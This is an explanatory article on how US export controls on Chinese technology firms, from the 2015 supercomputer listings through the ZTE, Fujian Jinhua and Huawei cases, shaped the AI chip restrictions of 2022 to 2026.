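# How earlier semiconductor export controls on China shaped later AI chip restrictions

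## What export controls on chips are, and how they changed between 2015 and 2026

Export controls are rules that require a government's permission before certain goods, software and technical knowledge can leave the country. Since October 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the machines that make such chips, out of China. Most of the legal tools are older, and American officials first used them against particular Chinese targets, starting with supercomputer centres in 2015, then the telecommunications companies ZTE and Huawei, the memory-chip maker Fujian Jinhua and the chip manufacturer SMIC.

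The main statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, carries it out through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

### From the list to the licence

A company that wants to ship an Nvidia H100, a chip that data centres use to train AI models, to Shanghai first checks the Commerce Control List, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts items into numbered categories (0 for nuclear materials, 3 for electronics) and gives each entry a code. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the BIS rule of 7 October, created entry 3A090 for chips of this class and 4A090 for computers that contain them. Each entry lists a reason for control, here "regional stability", and the Export Administration Regulations set out which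 destinations require a licence for that reason. In October 2022, the new entries required a licence for China but not for countries such as Germany. The United States imposed these controls alone, whereas many older entries come from agreements among supplier countries, first in the Cold War committee CoCom and since 1996 in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Exporters can ship goods that require a licence if the shipment qualifies for an exception or BIS approves their application. BIS left few exceptions for the new chip entries (one covers repairs to equipment that had reached China lawfully), and it expected these entries to bring in about 1,600 extra applications a year. Depending on the review policy, officials either weigh each application on its facts (case-by-case review) or refuse it unless the applicant shows strong reason to approve (a presumption of denial). BIS chose a presumption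 of denial for most applications under the October 2022 rule.

Some lawyers describe a presumption of denial as "effectively barring" exports, according to *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) clarified in October 2023 that it could still approve individual cases, so the presumption is not quite a ban. BIS can also change the policy easily. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, a stronger successor to the H100, to case-by-case review under strict conditions, which opened a path for exports to China. The chip stayed on the list and still needed a licence.

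BIS can also require a licence for certain sales without first publishing a rule, by writing to an individual company. It did this with Nvidia and its competitor AMD shortly before the October 2022 rule.

Violating the controls can bring criminal and civil penalties. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to selling its tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution that BIS had blacklisted a decade earlier, in 2015. The sales ran from 2015 to 2021. Cadence paid about $213 million to settle criminal and civil charges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Many of the rules apply only where the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, which limits a careless seller's liability.

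### Who receives it, what it is for, where it goes

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) sorts export controls by whether they apply to listed items, end users, end uses or services. American chip policy uses all four kinds, often in the same rule.

An end-user control depends on who receives the item. The best-known is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. An organisation can be listed if there is "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities contrary to American national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined where appropriate by the Treasury, adds organisations by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote. Since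 February 2015, for example, an American company has needed a licence to sell even an ordinary server processor to the National University of Defense Technology.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the item. Under the October 2022 rule, a seller needs a licence for many kinds of chip if it knows the chips will go into a supercomputer in China, whoever owns the machine. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 million billion operations a second) at 64-bit precision within 41,600 cubic feet.

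A country-wide control applies to every buyer in a country. Exporting an H100 to China requires a licence whether the buyer is a Chinese military laboratory, a Chinese shopping site or an American company that runs a data centre in Beijing.

Controls on services apply to people, so an American engineer needs a licence to maintain a Dutch machine in an advanced Chinese chip factory even if the EAR doesn't cover the machine itself. The October 2022 rule did not require this of a Dutch or Japanese engineer who worked for a non-American company, as an analysis in Lawfare pointed out.

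American export controls can also apply to goods made abroad. The de minimis rule exempts a foreign-made product if its share of controlled American content is low enough. A lithography machine (the tool that prints circuit patterns on silicon) built in the Netherlands with few American parts could therefore go to China without a licence from Washington until October 2023, when BIS set the permitted share for certain advanced machines at zero. The separate foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies American controls to goods made abroad with specified American technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no American parts.

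### The supply chain and who dominates it

Four activities matter most for an AI chip, and no country leads in all of them.

The first is design software, known as electronic design automation. Engineers need it because they cannot lay out tens of billions of transistors by hand. Three suppliers lead the market: Synopsys and Cadence, which are American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but does most of its work in the United States. Next is chip design itself, where American companies also lead. According to one estimate from 2022, Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China.

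Nvidia and AMD design their chips but send the designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. Taiwan's TSMC dominates advanced chip manufacturing, with South Korea's Samsung some way behind. China's leading foundry is SMIC. South Korea also dominates high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. In 2023 SK Hynix had 53 per cent of that market and Samsung 38 per cent, with Micron of the United States a distant third, according to *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

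Foundries in turn depend on chipmaking equipment, and companies in three countries dominate that market. ASML of the Netherlands leads in lithography. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. Tokyo Electron is a major Japanese supplier.

China's share of world chipmaking capacity rose from 9 per cent in 2011 to 16 per cent in 2021, nearly all of it in older generations of technology, or "nodes". Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a more advanced node. China now has about half of global capacity in the mature nodes, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

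The United States has no foundry to rival TSMC, yet every advanced foundry needs American tools and makes chips designed with American software, which gives Washington leverage over foundries in other countries. But a control on only one step of production works badly. When news broke in September 2022 that Nvidia and AMD could no longer sell their best chips to China, critics objected that the ban would give Chinese chip designers the customers they had always lacked. Gregory Allen, an analyst at CSIS, accepted this reasoning in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written days after the October rule. He argued, however, that the rule had answered the objection because BIS was now restricting chips, design software, manufacturing equipment and the components of that equipment all at once, so a Chinese designer who won those customers would struggle to get competitive chips made.

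### The main actions, 2015 to 2026

The first Trump administration mostly added companies to the Entity List one after another, which the Congressional Research Service calls an "actor-based approach". The Biden administration kept listing companies but relied more on controls by technology and by country. The second Trump administration has tightened some controls and loosened others, sometimes within weeks. The entries in the table below for October 2022 to August 2025 draw on the timelines of the Congressional Research Service and of Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025). The entry on the September 2025 rule on subsidiaries follows *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade lawyer Cui. The last entry follows *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

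| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| February 2015 | BIS puts four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List |
| April 2018 | The United States cuts ZTE off from American chips |
| October 2018 | BIS lists Fujian Jinhua |
| May 2019 | BIS lists Huawei |
| June 2019 | BIS lists five more Chinese supercomputing organisations |
| 2019 | The Dutch government holds back a licence for an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, the most advanced kind, bound for SMIC |
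| May 2020 | BIS extends its control to chips that foreign factories make for Huawei with American technology |
| December 2020 | BIS lists SMIC |
| April 2021 | BIS lists seven more supercomputing organisations, among them the chip designer Phytium |
| August 2022 | BIS restricts design software for the next generation of transistors |
| 7 October 2022 | BIS restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for the whole of China |
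| January 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands agree to restrict chipmaking equipment; their rules take effect in July and September |
| October 2023 | BIS tightens the limits on chips and covers the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts HBM and 24 types of equipment, and lists 140 organisations |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips |
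| April 2025 | The government tells Nvidia that its H20, a weaker chip for China, needs a licence |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| August 2025 | BIS approves H20 sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds |
| September 2025 | BIS extends Entity List restrictions to companies that listed ones own by half or more, then suspends the rule in November |
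| January 2026 | BIS moves H200-class chips for China to case-by-case review |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS requires licences for chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

Until 2022, the controls nearly always targeted named organisations. From October 2022, they also targeted China as a territory. As Allen pointed out at the time, no American export control depended on a company's country of ownership, so a Chinese cloud company could buy chips in India that it could not buy in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to close this gap in October 2023 by applying licence requirements to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. The rule of November 2026 applies the same idea to rented computing. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to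 American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to keep buyers from circumventing existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries".

### The rule of 7 October 2022

The October 2022 rule has two halves, one on computing and one on chip manufacturing. The computing half contains the list entries for chips and computers and the end-use control on supercomputers, and it extends American control over foreign-made goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. In the manufacturing half, BIS listed certain advanced chipmaking equipment, required a licence for any item under the EAR that a seller knows will help make chips at a Chinese factory working beyond set technical levels, and restricted the help Americans may give such factories. A temporary licence let companies keep assembling and testing chips in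 China until April 2023 if the customers were elsewhere. BIS put the first provisions into force at once and took comments afterwards, citing urgency.

BIS justified the controls on military and human-rights grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had given a broader reason. In a speech recounted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), he said that staying "a couple of generations ahead" of China was no longer enough and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". This goal concerns relative technological strength and goes well beyond denying parts to weapons laboratories.

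Allen estimated that the controls affected only about 1 percent of the world chip market by sales. But in *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*, published by CSIS in May 2023, he identified three ways they reversed 25 years of policy.

The clearest change was from controls on named users to controls on the whole country. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), BIS had long waived licence requirements for many sensitive items, in fields that included aerospace and microelectronics, if the Chinese buyer was civilian. That practice relied on officials being able to tell civilian from military buyers. By 2022 BIS no longer thought they could, and blamed "military-civil fusion", China's policy of joining its commercial and defence industries. But BIS fully reversed the practice only for AI chips. For equipment, it combined country-wide controls with rules that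 depended on what a factory makes, and it promised case-by-case review to factories in China whose owners were based in the United States or certain partner countries. HBM came under country-wide control only in December 2024.

The second reversal Allen described was from slowing China's progress to degrading the capabilities it already had. Earlier policy let China advance while staying about two nodes behind. The new rule cut off spare parts and American servicing for machines already installed in Chinese factories, which Allen wrote was intended to put SMIC's 14 nm production line out of business. His description fits the manufacturing controls better than the chip controls, which limited sales to roughly the state of the art of early 2020 and left China to fall behind gradually. In a later interview with The Wire China, Allen conceded that SMIC had kept its factory running and even advanced,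 which "really challenged the assumption underlying the policy".

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to raise the performance limits in its export controls every few years as technology advanced. The Biden administration appears to have intended to keep the limits fixed, so that the gap between the chips China could buy and the most advanced chips would widen as technology improved. However, BIS tightened the limits in 2023, and since January 2026 it has been willing to consider sales to China of a chip far above the original limit.

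Allen called October 2022 a "very big turning point" but told The Wire China that "there are some earlier antecedents you can point to". BIS itself cited its listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021 to justify its treatment of the 28 organisations, and it quoted the 2015 finding that the university's Tianhe supercomputers were believed to be used for nuclear explosive work. It added that "more conventional export control measures" would not be enough, because factories outside the United States make many of the parts.

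Two rules can look alike because officials copied the first or because both answer the same problem. Ideas also come from outside earlier controls. Allen traced many of those in the October 2022 rule to the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, published 18 months before. Below, therefore, an earlier control counts as having shaped a later one only where the text of a rule, an official or a close study shows the link, and anything less is called resemblance. Allen observed in October 2022 that the new restriction on foreign factories was "very similar" to the one that had crippled Huawei's chip-design subsidiary. That similarity alone would not establish a link, but the legal text does, because BIS wrote the provision for the 28 organisations into the same paragraph of the EAR that it had drafted for Huawei.

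## Cutting off single companies: ZTE and Fujian Jinhua

In 2018 the United States brought two large Chinese technology companies close to collapse, using a different legal instrument against each. It acted in April against ZTE, which made telephone networks and smartphones, and in October against Fujian Jinhua, which was about to start making memory chips in volume. ZTE won a reprieve within three months, but Jinhua's factory fell idle.

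### ZTE: from Iran to the guilty plea

In December 2010 ZTE signed contracts, each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, to build mobile and landline networks in Iran. The contracts required American components, which ZTE could not legally ship there without a licence. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*, ZTE sent about $32 million worth of American goods to Iran anyway between January 2010 and January 2016. It had meant to buy the embargoed parts through a company called Beijing 8 Star, to keep its own name off the purchases. Instead, it shipped them itself, packing them among its own products and leaving them off the customs forms. In September 2011 four senior managers signed a memo proposing more such "isolation companies".

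Reuters reported on the Iranian business in March 2012. ZTE paused its shipments, then resumed them while a grand jury was investigating, and let its lawyers unknowingly give the government false assurances that the trade had ended. The lawyers had hired forensic accountants to review ZTE's records, so the company assigned about 13 employees to delete everything about the resumed sales from the databases.

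The Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016. The prospect of losing American parts led the company to negotiate, according to the Benton Institute's *ZTE to Pay $892 Million to U.S*. A year later ZTE agreed to plead guilty to criminal charges and admitted 380 violations of the EAR. The combined penalty was $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million. BIS suspended the other $300 million and a seven-year ban on ZTE's access to American exports, on the condition that ZTE broke no more rules and answered the bureau's questions truthfully.

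### The denial order and its reversal

The settlement broke down over staff discipline. In letters of November 2016 and July 2017, ZTE had told the government that it had punished or would punish 39 employees and officials involved in the violations. In February 2018 BIS asked for details, including pay and bonuses. ZTE then admitted that it had not sent the promised letters of reprimand and all but one of the employees concerned had received their 2016 bonuses.

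ZTE argued that nobody would knowingly risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to spare some employees a reprimand. In its order of 15 April 2018 (Federal Register, 2018), BIS answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation, and that if $892 million had not made the company truthful, another $300 million was unlikely to. It therefore activated the ban. ZTE (2018) protested that it had found the errors itself and reported them immediately, and that it had spent over $50 million on export compliance in 2017. The first claim is doubtful, because ZTE made its first admission in a telephone call on 6 March, a month after BIS had asked for the records.

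The legal name for such a ban is a denial order, and it is harsher than an Entity List entry. It punishes a violation and usually runs for a fixed term, in ZTE's case until March 2025. During that term, nobody may export anything subject to the EAR to the company or service the American equipment it already owns, and the company may not apply for or use a licence. An Entity List entry requires no violation and has no end date, but suppliers can still ask BIS for a licence to sell to the listed company, which they cannot do for a company under a denial order.

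American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm chips and Corning glass, according to a note on the legal news site JD Supra. That share understates ZTE's dependence, because a phone cannot be sold without its processor. ZTE could not easily switch suppliers because, as Allen explained in his CSIS account of the case, international telecommunications standards specify many American chips. Production and sales stopped, and within months the company, which had been profitable and growing fast, faced bankruptcy.

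President Trump then intervened at the personal request of Chinese leader Xi Jinping. Beijing had made clear that there would be no trade talks unless they covered ZTE, according to CSIS's *ZTE, the Telecom Wars, and Cyber Spies*, a 2018 brief. Trump announced on Twitter that he would help the company, and members of Congress responded by trying to reimpose the sanctions. The brief favored a reprieve, arguing that destroying ZTE would not improve American security and would speed up the damage to American technological leadership.

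The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved a new settlement on 8 June and lifted the ban on 13 July. Its *Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018* (2018) contains the terms. ZTE paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow with an American bank, which it would forfeit if it broke the conditions. With the $361 million it had paid to BIS in 2017, the civil penalty came to $1.761 billion. ZTE also accepted ten years of probation, which has not yet ended. If the company fails to comply during that time, BIS can activate a new ten-year denial order.

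BIS rejected a further fine as useless in April but accepted a much larger one in June, after the politics had changed. The case showed that Washington could stop a company of ZTE's size within weeks, and that a Chinese leader could get such a decision reversed by raising it with the president.

### Fujian Jinhua: a factory that had barely started

Fujian Jinhua, founded in 2016 and backed mainly by the provincial government of Fujian, was one of three companies China had chosen to enter the memory chip market. It was to make dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of phones and computers. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM market. UMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, was developing the technology for Jinhua and had sent it engineers.

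According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), by that autumn Jinhua had a $6 billion plant, about 1,000 staff and a pilot line that produced 5,000 usable wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month. It was within months of its deadline for starting full production, at about 60,000 wafers a month.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Fujian Jinhua on 30 October 2018. BIS's *Addition of an Entity to the Entity List* (2018) justifies the listing on the ground that Jinhua "poses a significant risk of becoming involved" in activities that could harm national security. Micron had already sued Jinhua and UMC, accusing them of stealing its trade secrets, but BIS did not base the listing on theft or on a breach of export rules. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company,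 Ltd* (2018), Jinhua was close to completing a large amount of new capacity, probably with American technology, and its output would threaten the long-term viability of the American companies that supply memory for military systems. The feared harm was thus commercial, at least at first, and would come from Jinhua's memory sales regardless of who bought the chips or how they used them.

From that day suppliers needed a licence to provide Jinhua with anything subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial. Applied Materials staff left at once, and KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers. ASML pulled out within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Many of Jinhua's employees learned that their foreign colleagues were leaving only after they had left. The listing covered technology as well as goods, so an American engineer who taught Jinhua's staff how to adjust a machine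 could need a licence even if no goods crossed a border.

This was enough to stop a factory that already owned a working pilot line because Jinhua still needed outside engineers and more machines. After a chipmaker buys machines, engineers have to install each one, adjust it until it gives stable results, and then tune the whole sequence of steps until enough of the chips on each wafer work. The equipment makers know the machines best, and UMC's engineers knew the manufacturing process. Jinhua lost both groups while its output was a twelfth of the planned volume. It also lost its supply of the additional machines it needed to expand.

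Jinhua lacked the experienced staff and sales income that an established manufacturer would have had in the same position. It looked for replacement equipment in Japan and South Korea, and the Beijing toolmaker Naura kept delivering, but neither made up for the loss of ASML's lithography machines. In January 2019, Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that production would halt by March as imported materials ran out.

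A criminal case also contributed. In early November, days after BIS listed Jinhua, American prosecutors charged it and UMC with stealing Micron's secrets. UMC had suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October because of the export ban, but some of its engineers left Jinhua straight after the charges, the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay reported. More than 200 of about 300 eventually went home, leaving Jinhua without people experienced in expanding and running DRAM production. Because the listing and the charges came days apart, their effects are hard to separate.

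Cutting off Jinhua also hurt American suppliers. In November 2018 Applied Materials forecast weak sales, partly because it had been counting on "meaningful" sales to Jinhua.

Jinhua's workers hoped for a rescue like ZTE's. "We only hope the government sees us as important as ZTE," one engineer told Bloomberg. But ZTE's ban was a punishment for admitted violations, and BIS could lift it in exchange for a fine. With Jinhua, officials objected to the factory's future output, which a fine would not have addressed.

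UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving a stolen trade secret, and Micron settled with Jinhua in December 2023, as China's state-run Global Times reported. In February 2024 Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges after a trial without a jury. Prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. An acquittal does not remove a company from the Entity List. BIS needed only "reasonable cause to believe" that Jinhua posed a risk, a far lower standard than a criminal court's, and the risk BIS described did not depend on the theft.

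*Blacklisted Chinese DRAM maker reportedly producing for Huawei* (Lu, November 2022) relayed a Nikkei Asia report that Huawei engineers were helping to refit Jinhua's factory to make logic chips, which process data, for Huawei. The consultancy Sinolytics judges in *China's DRAM makers find opportunity as global memory supply stays tight* that Jinhua has made little progress as a memory maker.

China's DRAM industry has fared much better. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), another of the three chosen companies, was still off the Entity List in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims* summarises a forecast that CXMT will end 2026 with capacity for about 350,000 wafers a month, 25,000 fewer than Micron. According to the same research,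 Beijing is pressing CXMT to share its technology with Jinhua. If the purpose in 2018 was to protect American memory makers from subsidised Chinese capacity, stopping one company gave them some time, but the capacity grew at other companies.

### From front companies to national champions

The Entity List was designed mainly to warn exporters about obscure buyers, not companies like ZTE and Fujian Jinhua. Cordell Hull, who ran BIS as acting under secretary in 2019 and 2020, described how its use changed in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2023). When the list began in 1997, it mostly named front companies that diverted controlled goods, and people or organisations involved in spreading weapons technology. By 2023 BIS was also using it against large multinationals and "national champions", companies that a government backs to lead an industry. Hull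 counted 631 parties in China on the list.

Huawei's listing in 2019 brought the Entity List to wide public attention, according to Hull, but the ZTE and Jinhua cases had already shown the damage it could do to a large manufacturer. BIS also widened the grounds for listing, naming companies for taking part in the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, for activities in the South China Sea and for the theft of trade secrets. In October 2022 it made clear that a company could also be listed if its own government persistently prevented American officials from checking how the company used American goods.

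Hull welcomed this growth but thought the list had serious weaknesses, including its timing. The regulations allow BIS to list a company because it poses a significant risk, yet in Hull's experience listings are "almost always for conduct that has already occurred". By then the technology may be in use, and a listing cannot recover components that a military already has. Hull pointed out that BIS listed several companies for supporting a Chinese balloon programme only after a suspected spy balloon had flown, and urged officials to act on the risk of future harm more often. Jinhua was an exception to the usual timing, because BIS listed it for what its factory was about to do. Acting before volume production also helps to explain why the effect was so severe.

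The other weakness is that BIS lists a company by name, alias and address, and adds its subsidiaries one by one. The Jinhua entry gives the company's full name, the abbreviation JHICC and an address in an industrial park in Jinjiang. That works for a company with one large plant. But a trading company can register a new name or move to a new office in a few days, and an exporter who checks the list will then find no match. Large groups can also buy through a subsidiary that BIS has not named.

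BIS listed Inspur, a big Chinese server maker, in March 2023. The next month, Hull told the commission that this kind of evasion was "reportedly happening" at Inspur, relying on a Wall Street Journal report about a loophole that let American technology keep reaching the company. BIS had chosen the right target, but exporters could still legally supply parts of the business.

Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium with Chinese government backing in November 2020. Huawei reportedly transferred some research teams and design capabilities with it, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS never listed Honor, either as a Huawei affiliate or in its own right, so Honor could resume buying from and working with American companies. Whether this was evasion depends on the purpose of the controls. The forced sale of a large business was a success if BIS wanted to weaken Huawei,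 but not if it wanted to keep Huawei's engineers away from American technology, because some of them regained access by changing employer.

Inspur's subsidiaries and Honor would need different remedies. Hull suggested that BIS look for a way to cover related companies more completely, and the bureau's short-lived September 2025 rule on subsidiaries did so. The rule added more than 20,000 companies, according to The Wire China. An ownership test can cover an unnamed subsidiary but not a business like Honor once the listed company has sold it, so officials have to decide case by case whether the buyer is really independent.

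Enforcement is also difficult. In the 2021 financial year BIS processed 41,446 licence applications and completed 1,030 checks on how buyers were using the goods. Checks in China require the Chinese government's advance approval and often involve long delays. Hull asked Congress for more money for the bureau and more denial orders against companies that break the rules.

### What later policy took from the two cases

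The chip controls of October 2022 avoid the naming problem because every buyer in China, whatever its name or address, needs a licence for an advanced AI chip. BIS gave military-civil fusion as its reason, which is a related but different problem from the evasion of earlier listings. The Inspur case cannot have influenced the rule, since Inspur was listed five months after it.

The restrictions on chip factories look even more as if they came from the Jinhua case. In 2018 a Chinese plant lost its American machines, spare parts and engineers all at once, and in 2022 BIS cut off all three for advanced Chinese factories as a class. The 2022 rule also restricted the work of American engineers directly, whereas the Jinhua listing had affected them through the goods and technology they handled. But BIS justified the 2022 rule by citing weapons and surveillance, while it had justified the Jinhua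 listing by citing the economic health of American memory makers. Hull compared the restriction on American engineers to the Treasury's financial sanctions. Without a statement from an official who worked on the rule, these similarities don't establish that the Jinhua case shaped it.

The evidence for ZTE is somewhat better, though its influence was indirect. Allen argues that the April 2018 ban convinced China's leaders, years before the Biden administration wrote its rule, that they had to free themselves from American chips. By 2022, in Allen's reading, the risk of driving China towards self-sufficiency was no longer much of a reason to hold back from broad controls, since China was already trying as hard as it could. A senior American official told CSIS that even before October 2022, "on a scale of one to ten, China was already an eleven". That supports Allen's claim about how officials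 saw China's efforts, but the part ZTE played in their decision is Allen's own reconstruction.

In August 2025, the second Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Some former officials objected that it was bargaining over national security. The Congressional Research Service reports that they said this could contradict a past American practice of refusing to negotiate export controls with China. ZTE's reprieve seven years earlier, under the same president, was at least one exception to that practice. However, ZTE paid penalties for violations it had admitted, while Nvidia was to hand over part of its income from lawful sales.

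Hull links the Entity List to later chip policy most clearly through Huawei. He testified that the growing use of the list "forced" the government to strengthen the means of enforcing it. Huawei's suppliers could avoid the original restrictions by moving production out of the United States, so BIS responded with its 2020 rule on foreign factories.

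## Huawei and the rule that reaches foreign factories

Huawei was harder to cut off than ZTE or Fujian Jinhua because it designed many of its own chips and had them made in Taiwan. In late 2018 only Apple and Huawei sold smartphones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the processors for both. A ban on American exports did not stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer. BIS listed Huawei in May 2019 and, over the next fifteen months, rewrote the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to control those chips too. The rewritten rule later became the basis of the AI chip controls.

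### What the 2019 listing missed

The listing took effect on 16 May 2019 and covered Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States. BIS added 46 more affiliates that August and another 38 a year later, many of them cloud-computing businesses. According to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, the initial stated purpose was to punish Huawei for selling technology to Iran, lying to American officials and destroying evidence. Officials also worried about Huawei's part in building 5G networks, and later about its phones and chip designs.

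An Entity List entry restricts only items "subject to the EAR". BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) that these can include American-made goods anywhere, but foreign-made goods only if they contain more than a de minimis share of controlled US content or meet the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). The older FDPR covered foreign products controlled for national security reasons, along with certain military and space items, and only for particular destination countries. Many of the chips Huawei bought fell outside both the de minimis rule and the FDPR.

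This gap also let the American chipmakers Intel, Qualcomm and Xilinx keep selling Huawei many types of advanced chips that they produced outside the United States.

Huawei's switch to its own chip designs mattered more. HiSilicon, its chip-design subsidiary, used American software to design replacements for American chips, and foreign foundries made them on American machines. Industry sources told CSIS that this switch, not blocked deliveries under the listing, was the main reason American suppliers were losing sales. The listing was therefore costing American companies business while Huawei still got its chips. In May 2020, Wilbur Ross, then secretary of commerce, complained of Huawei's "indigenization effort" but noted that it was "still dependent on U.S. technologies", a dependence that BIS targeted with its next rule.

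### How the rule tests a foreign-made chip

The FDPR that BIS wrote for Huawei has two conditions, one about how an item was made and the other about who will receive it. If an item meets both, it is subject to the EAR and the seller needs a licence, even if the seller, the factory and the buyer are all outside the United States.

An item can meet the production condition in two ways. It may be the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, such as a circuit design made with American design software. Or it may come from a factory that is itself a direct product of such technology or software, or that has a "major component" that is. BIS specified technology and software for electronics, computers and telecommunications, including some that exporters can send to most countries without a licence.

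A "major component" is any equipment essential to production. When a company asked what "essential" meant, BIS answered that any equipment in the specified categories counts if a factory uses it at any stage, from product engineering to quality assurance, so a single testing machine is enough. A tool built outside the United States from American technology also counts. Few advanced foundries could avoid meeting this condition.

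The condition about the buyer depends on what the seller knows. BIS marked Huawei's entries on the Entity List with a "footnote 1", and the control applies when a seller has "knowledge" that the item is for a company with that mark. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is the case, and deliberately avoiding the facts does not exempt a seller. But a seller deceived by a customer may lack this knowledge.

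BIS reviews most of the resulting applications under a presumption of denial. Since August 2020, it has considered applications case by case for items that can support only telecommunications equipment below the 5G level, such as 4G.

### From Huawei's designs to any chip for Huawei

The version of 15 May 2020 also required the chip's design to come from Huawei or one of its listed affiliates. BIS gave the example of a foreign foundry that uses equipment based on American technology to make a chip to a listed company's design. The finished chip was subject to the EAR, and the foundry needed a licence to deliver it to Huawei. This ended HiSilicon's arrangement with TSMC, apart from chips already in production.

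Huawei could still buy foreign-made chips designed by other companies. Several commenters on the May rule pointed this out, and BIS closed the gap on 17 August. BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) applies the production condition to chips from a plant that depends on American technology, "no matter from whose design". It also widens the condition about the buyer to cover any transaction to which Huawei is a party, in any role, and any chip that will go into equipment Huawei makes, buys or orders. A foundry therefore can't avoid the rule by delivering to a contract manufacturer that assembles Huawei's phones.

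BIS said it made the change because Huawei had been using foundries' design rules, the specifications a chip must meet for a given factory to make it, to obtain chips that the EAR did not cover. It also said this gap was unfair to companies whose comparable chips already needed a licence. Foundries had complained to BIS, too, that they often couldn't tell whose design a chip was, since several companies may contribute to one.

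A phone processor might be designed by an engineer in Shenzhen with American software, made by TSMC in Taiwan on American tools, and used in a Huawei phone. If its American content is below the de minimis share, whether TSMC needs a licence depends on the date and, for three months in 2020, on who employs the engineer.

| Rule in force | The engineer works for HiSilicon | The engineer works for an unrelated company that sells the chip to Huawei |
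|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry, May 2019 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| FDPR of May 2020 | Licence needed | No licence needed |
| FDPR of August 2020 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

In 2019, the listing does not apply because a processor made in Taiwan is not subject to the EAR. In May 2020, HiSilicon's chip becomes subject to the EAR because it is made with American tools, but the unrelated company's chip does not because Huawei did not design it. From August, the rule depends only on the tools and the buyer, so it covers both chips. If the unrelated company sold the same processor to a Chinese phone maker that BIS had not listed, TSMC would need no licence under any of the three rules.

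### What Huawei lost

The August rule left Huawei with a large stockpile, the chips that Washington was still willing to license, and those it could get from less advanced Chinese factories. Huawei's worldwide revenue fell by 28.5 per cent between 2020 and 2021, according to CSIS. Its phone business suffered most because phones need advanced chips in large numbers. Huawei sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it told investors that it hoped to sell 30 million that year, 88 per cent fewer.

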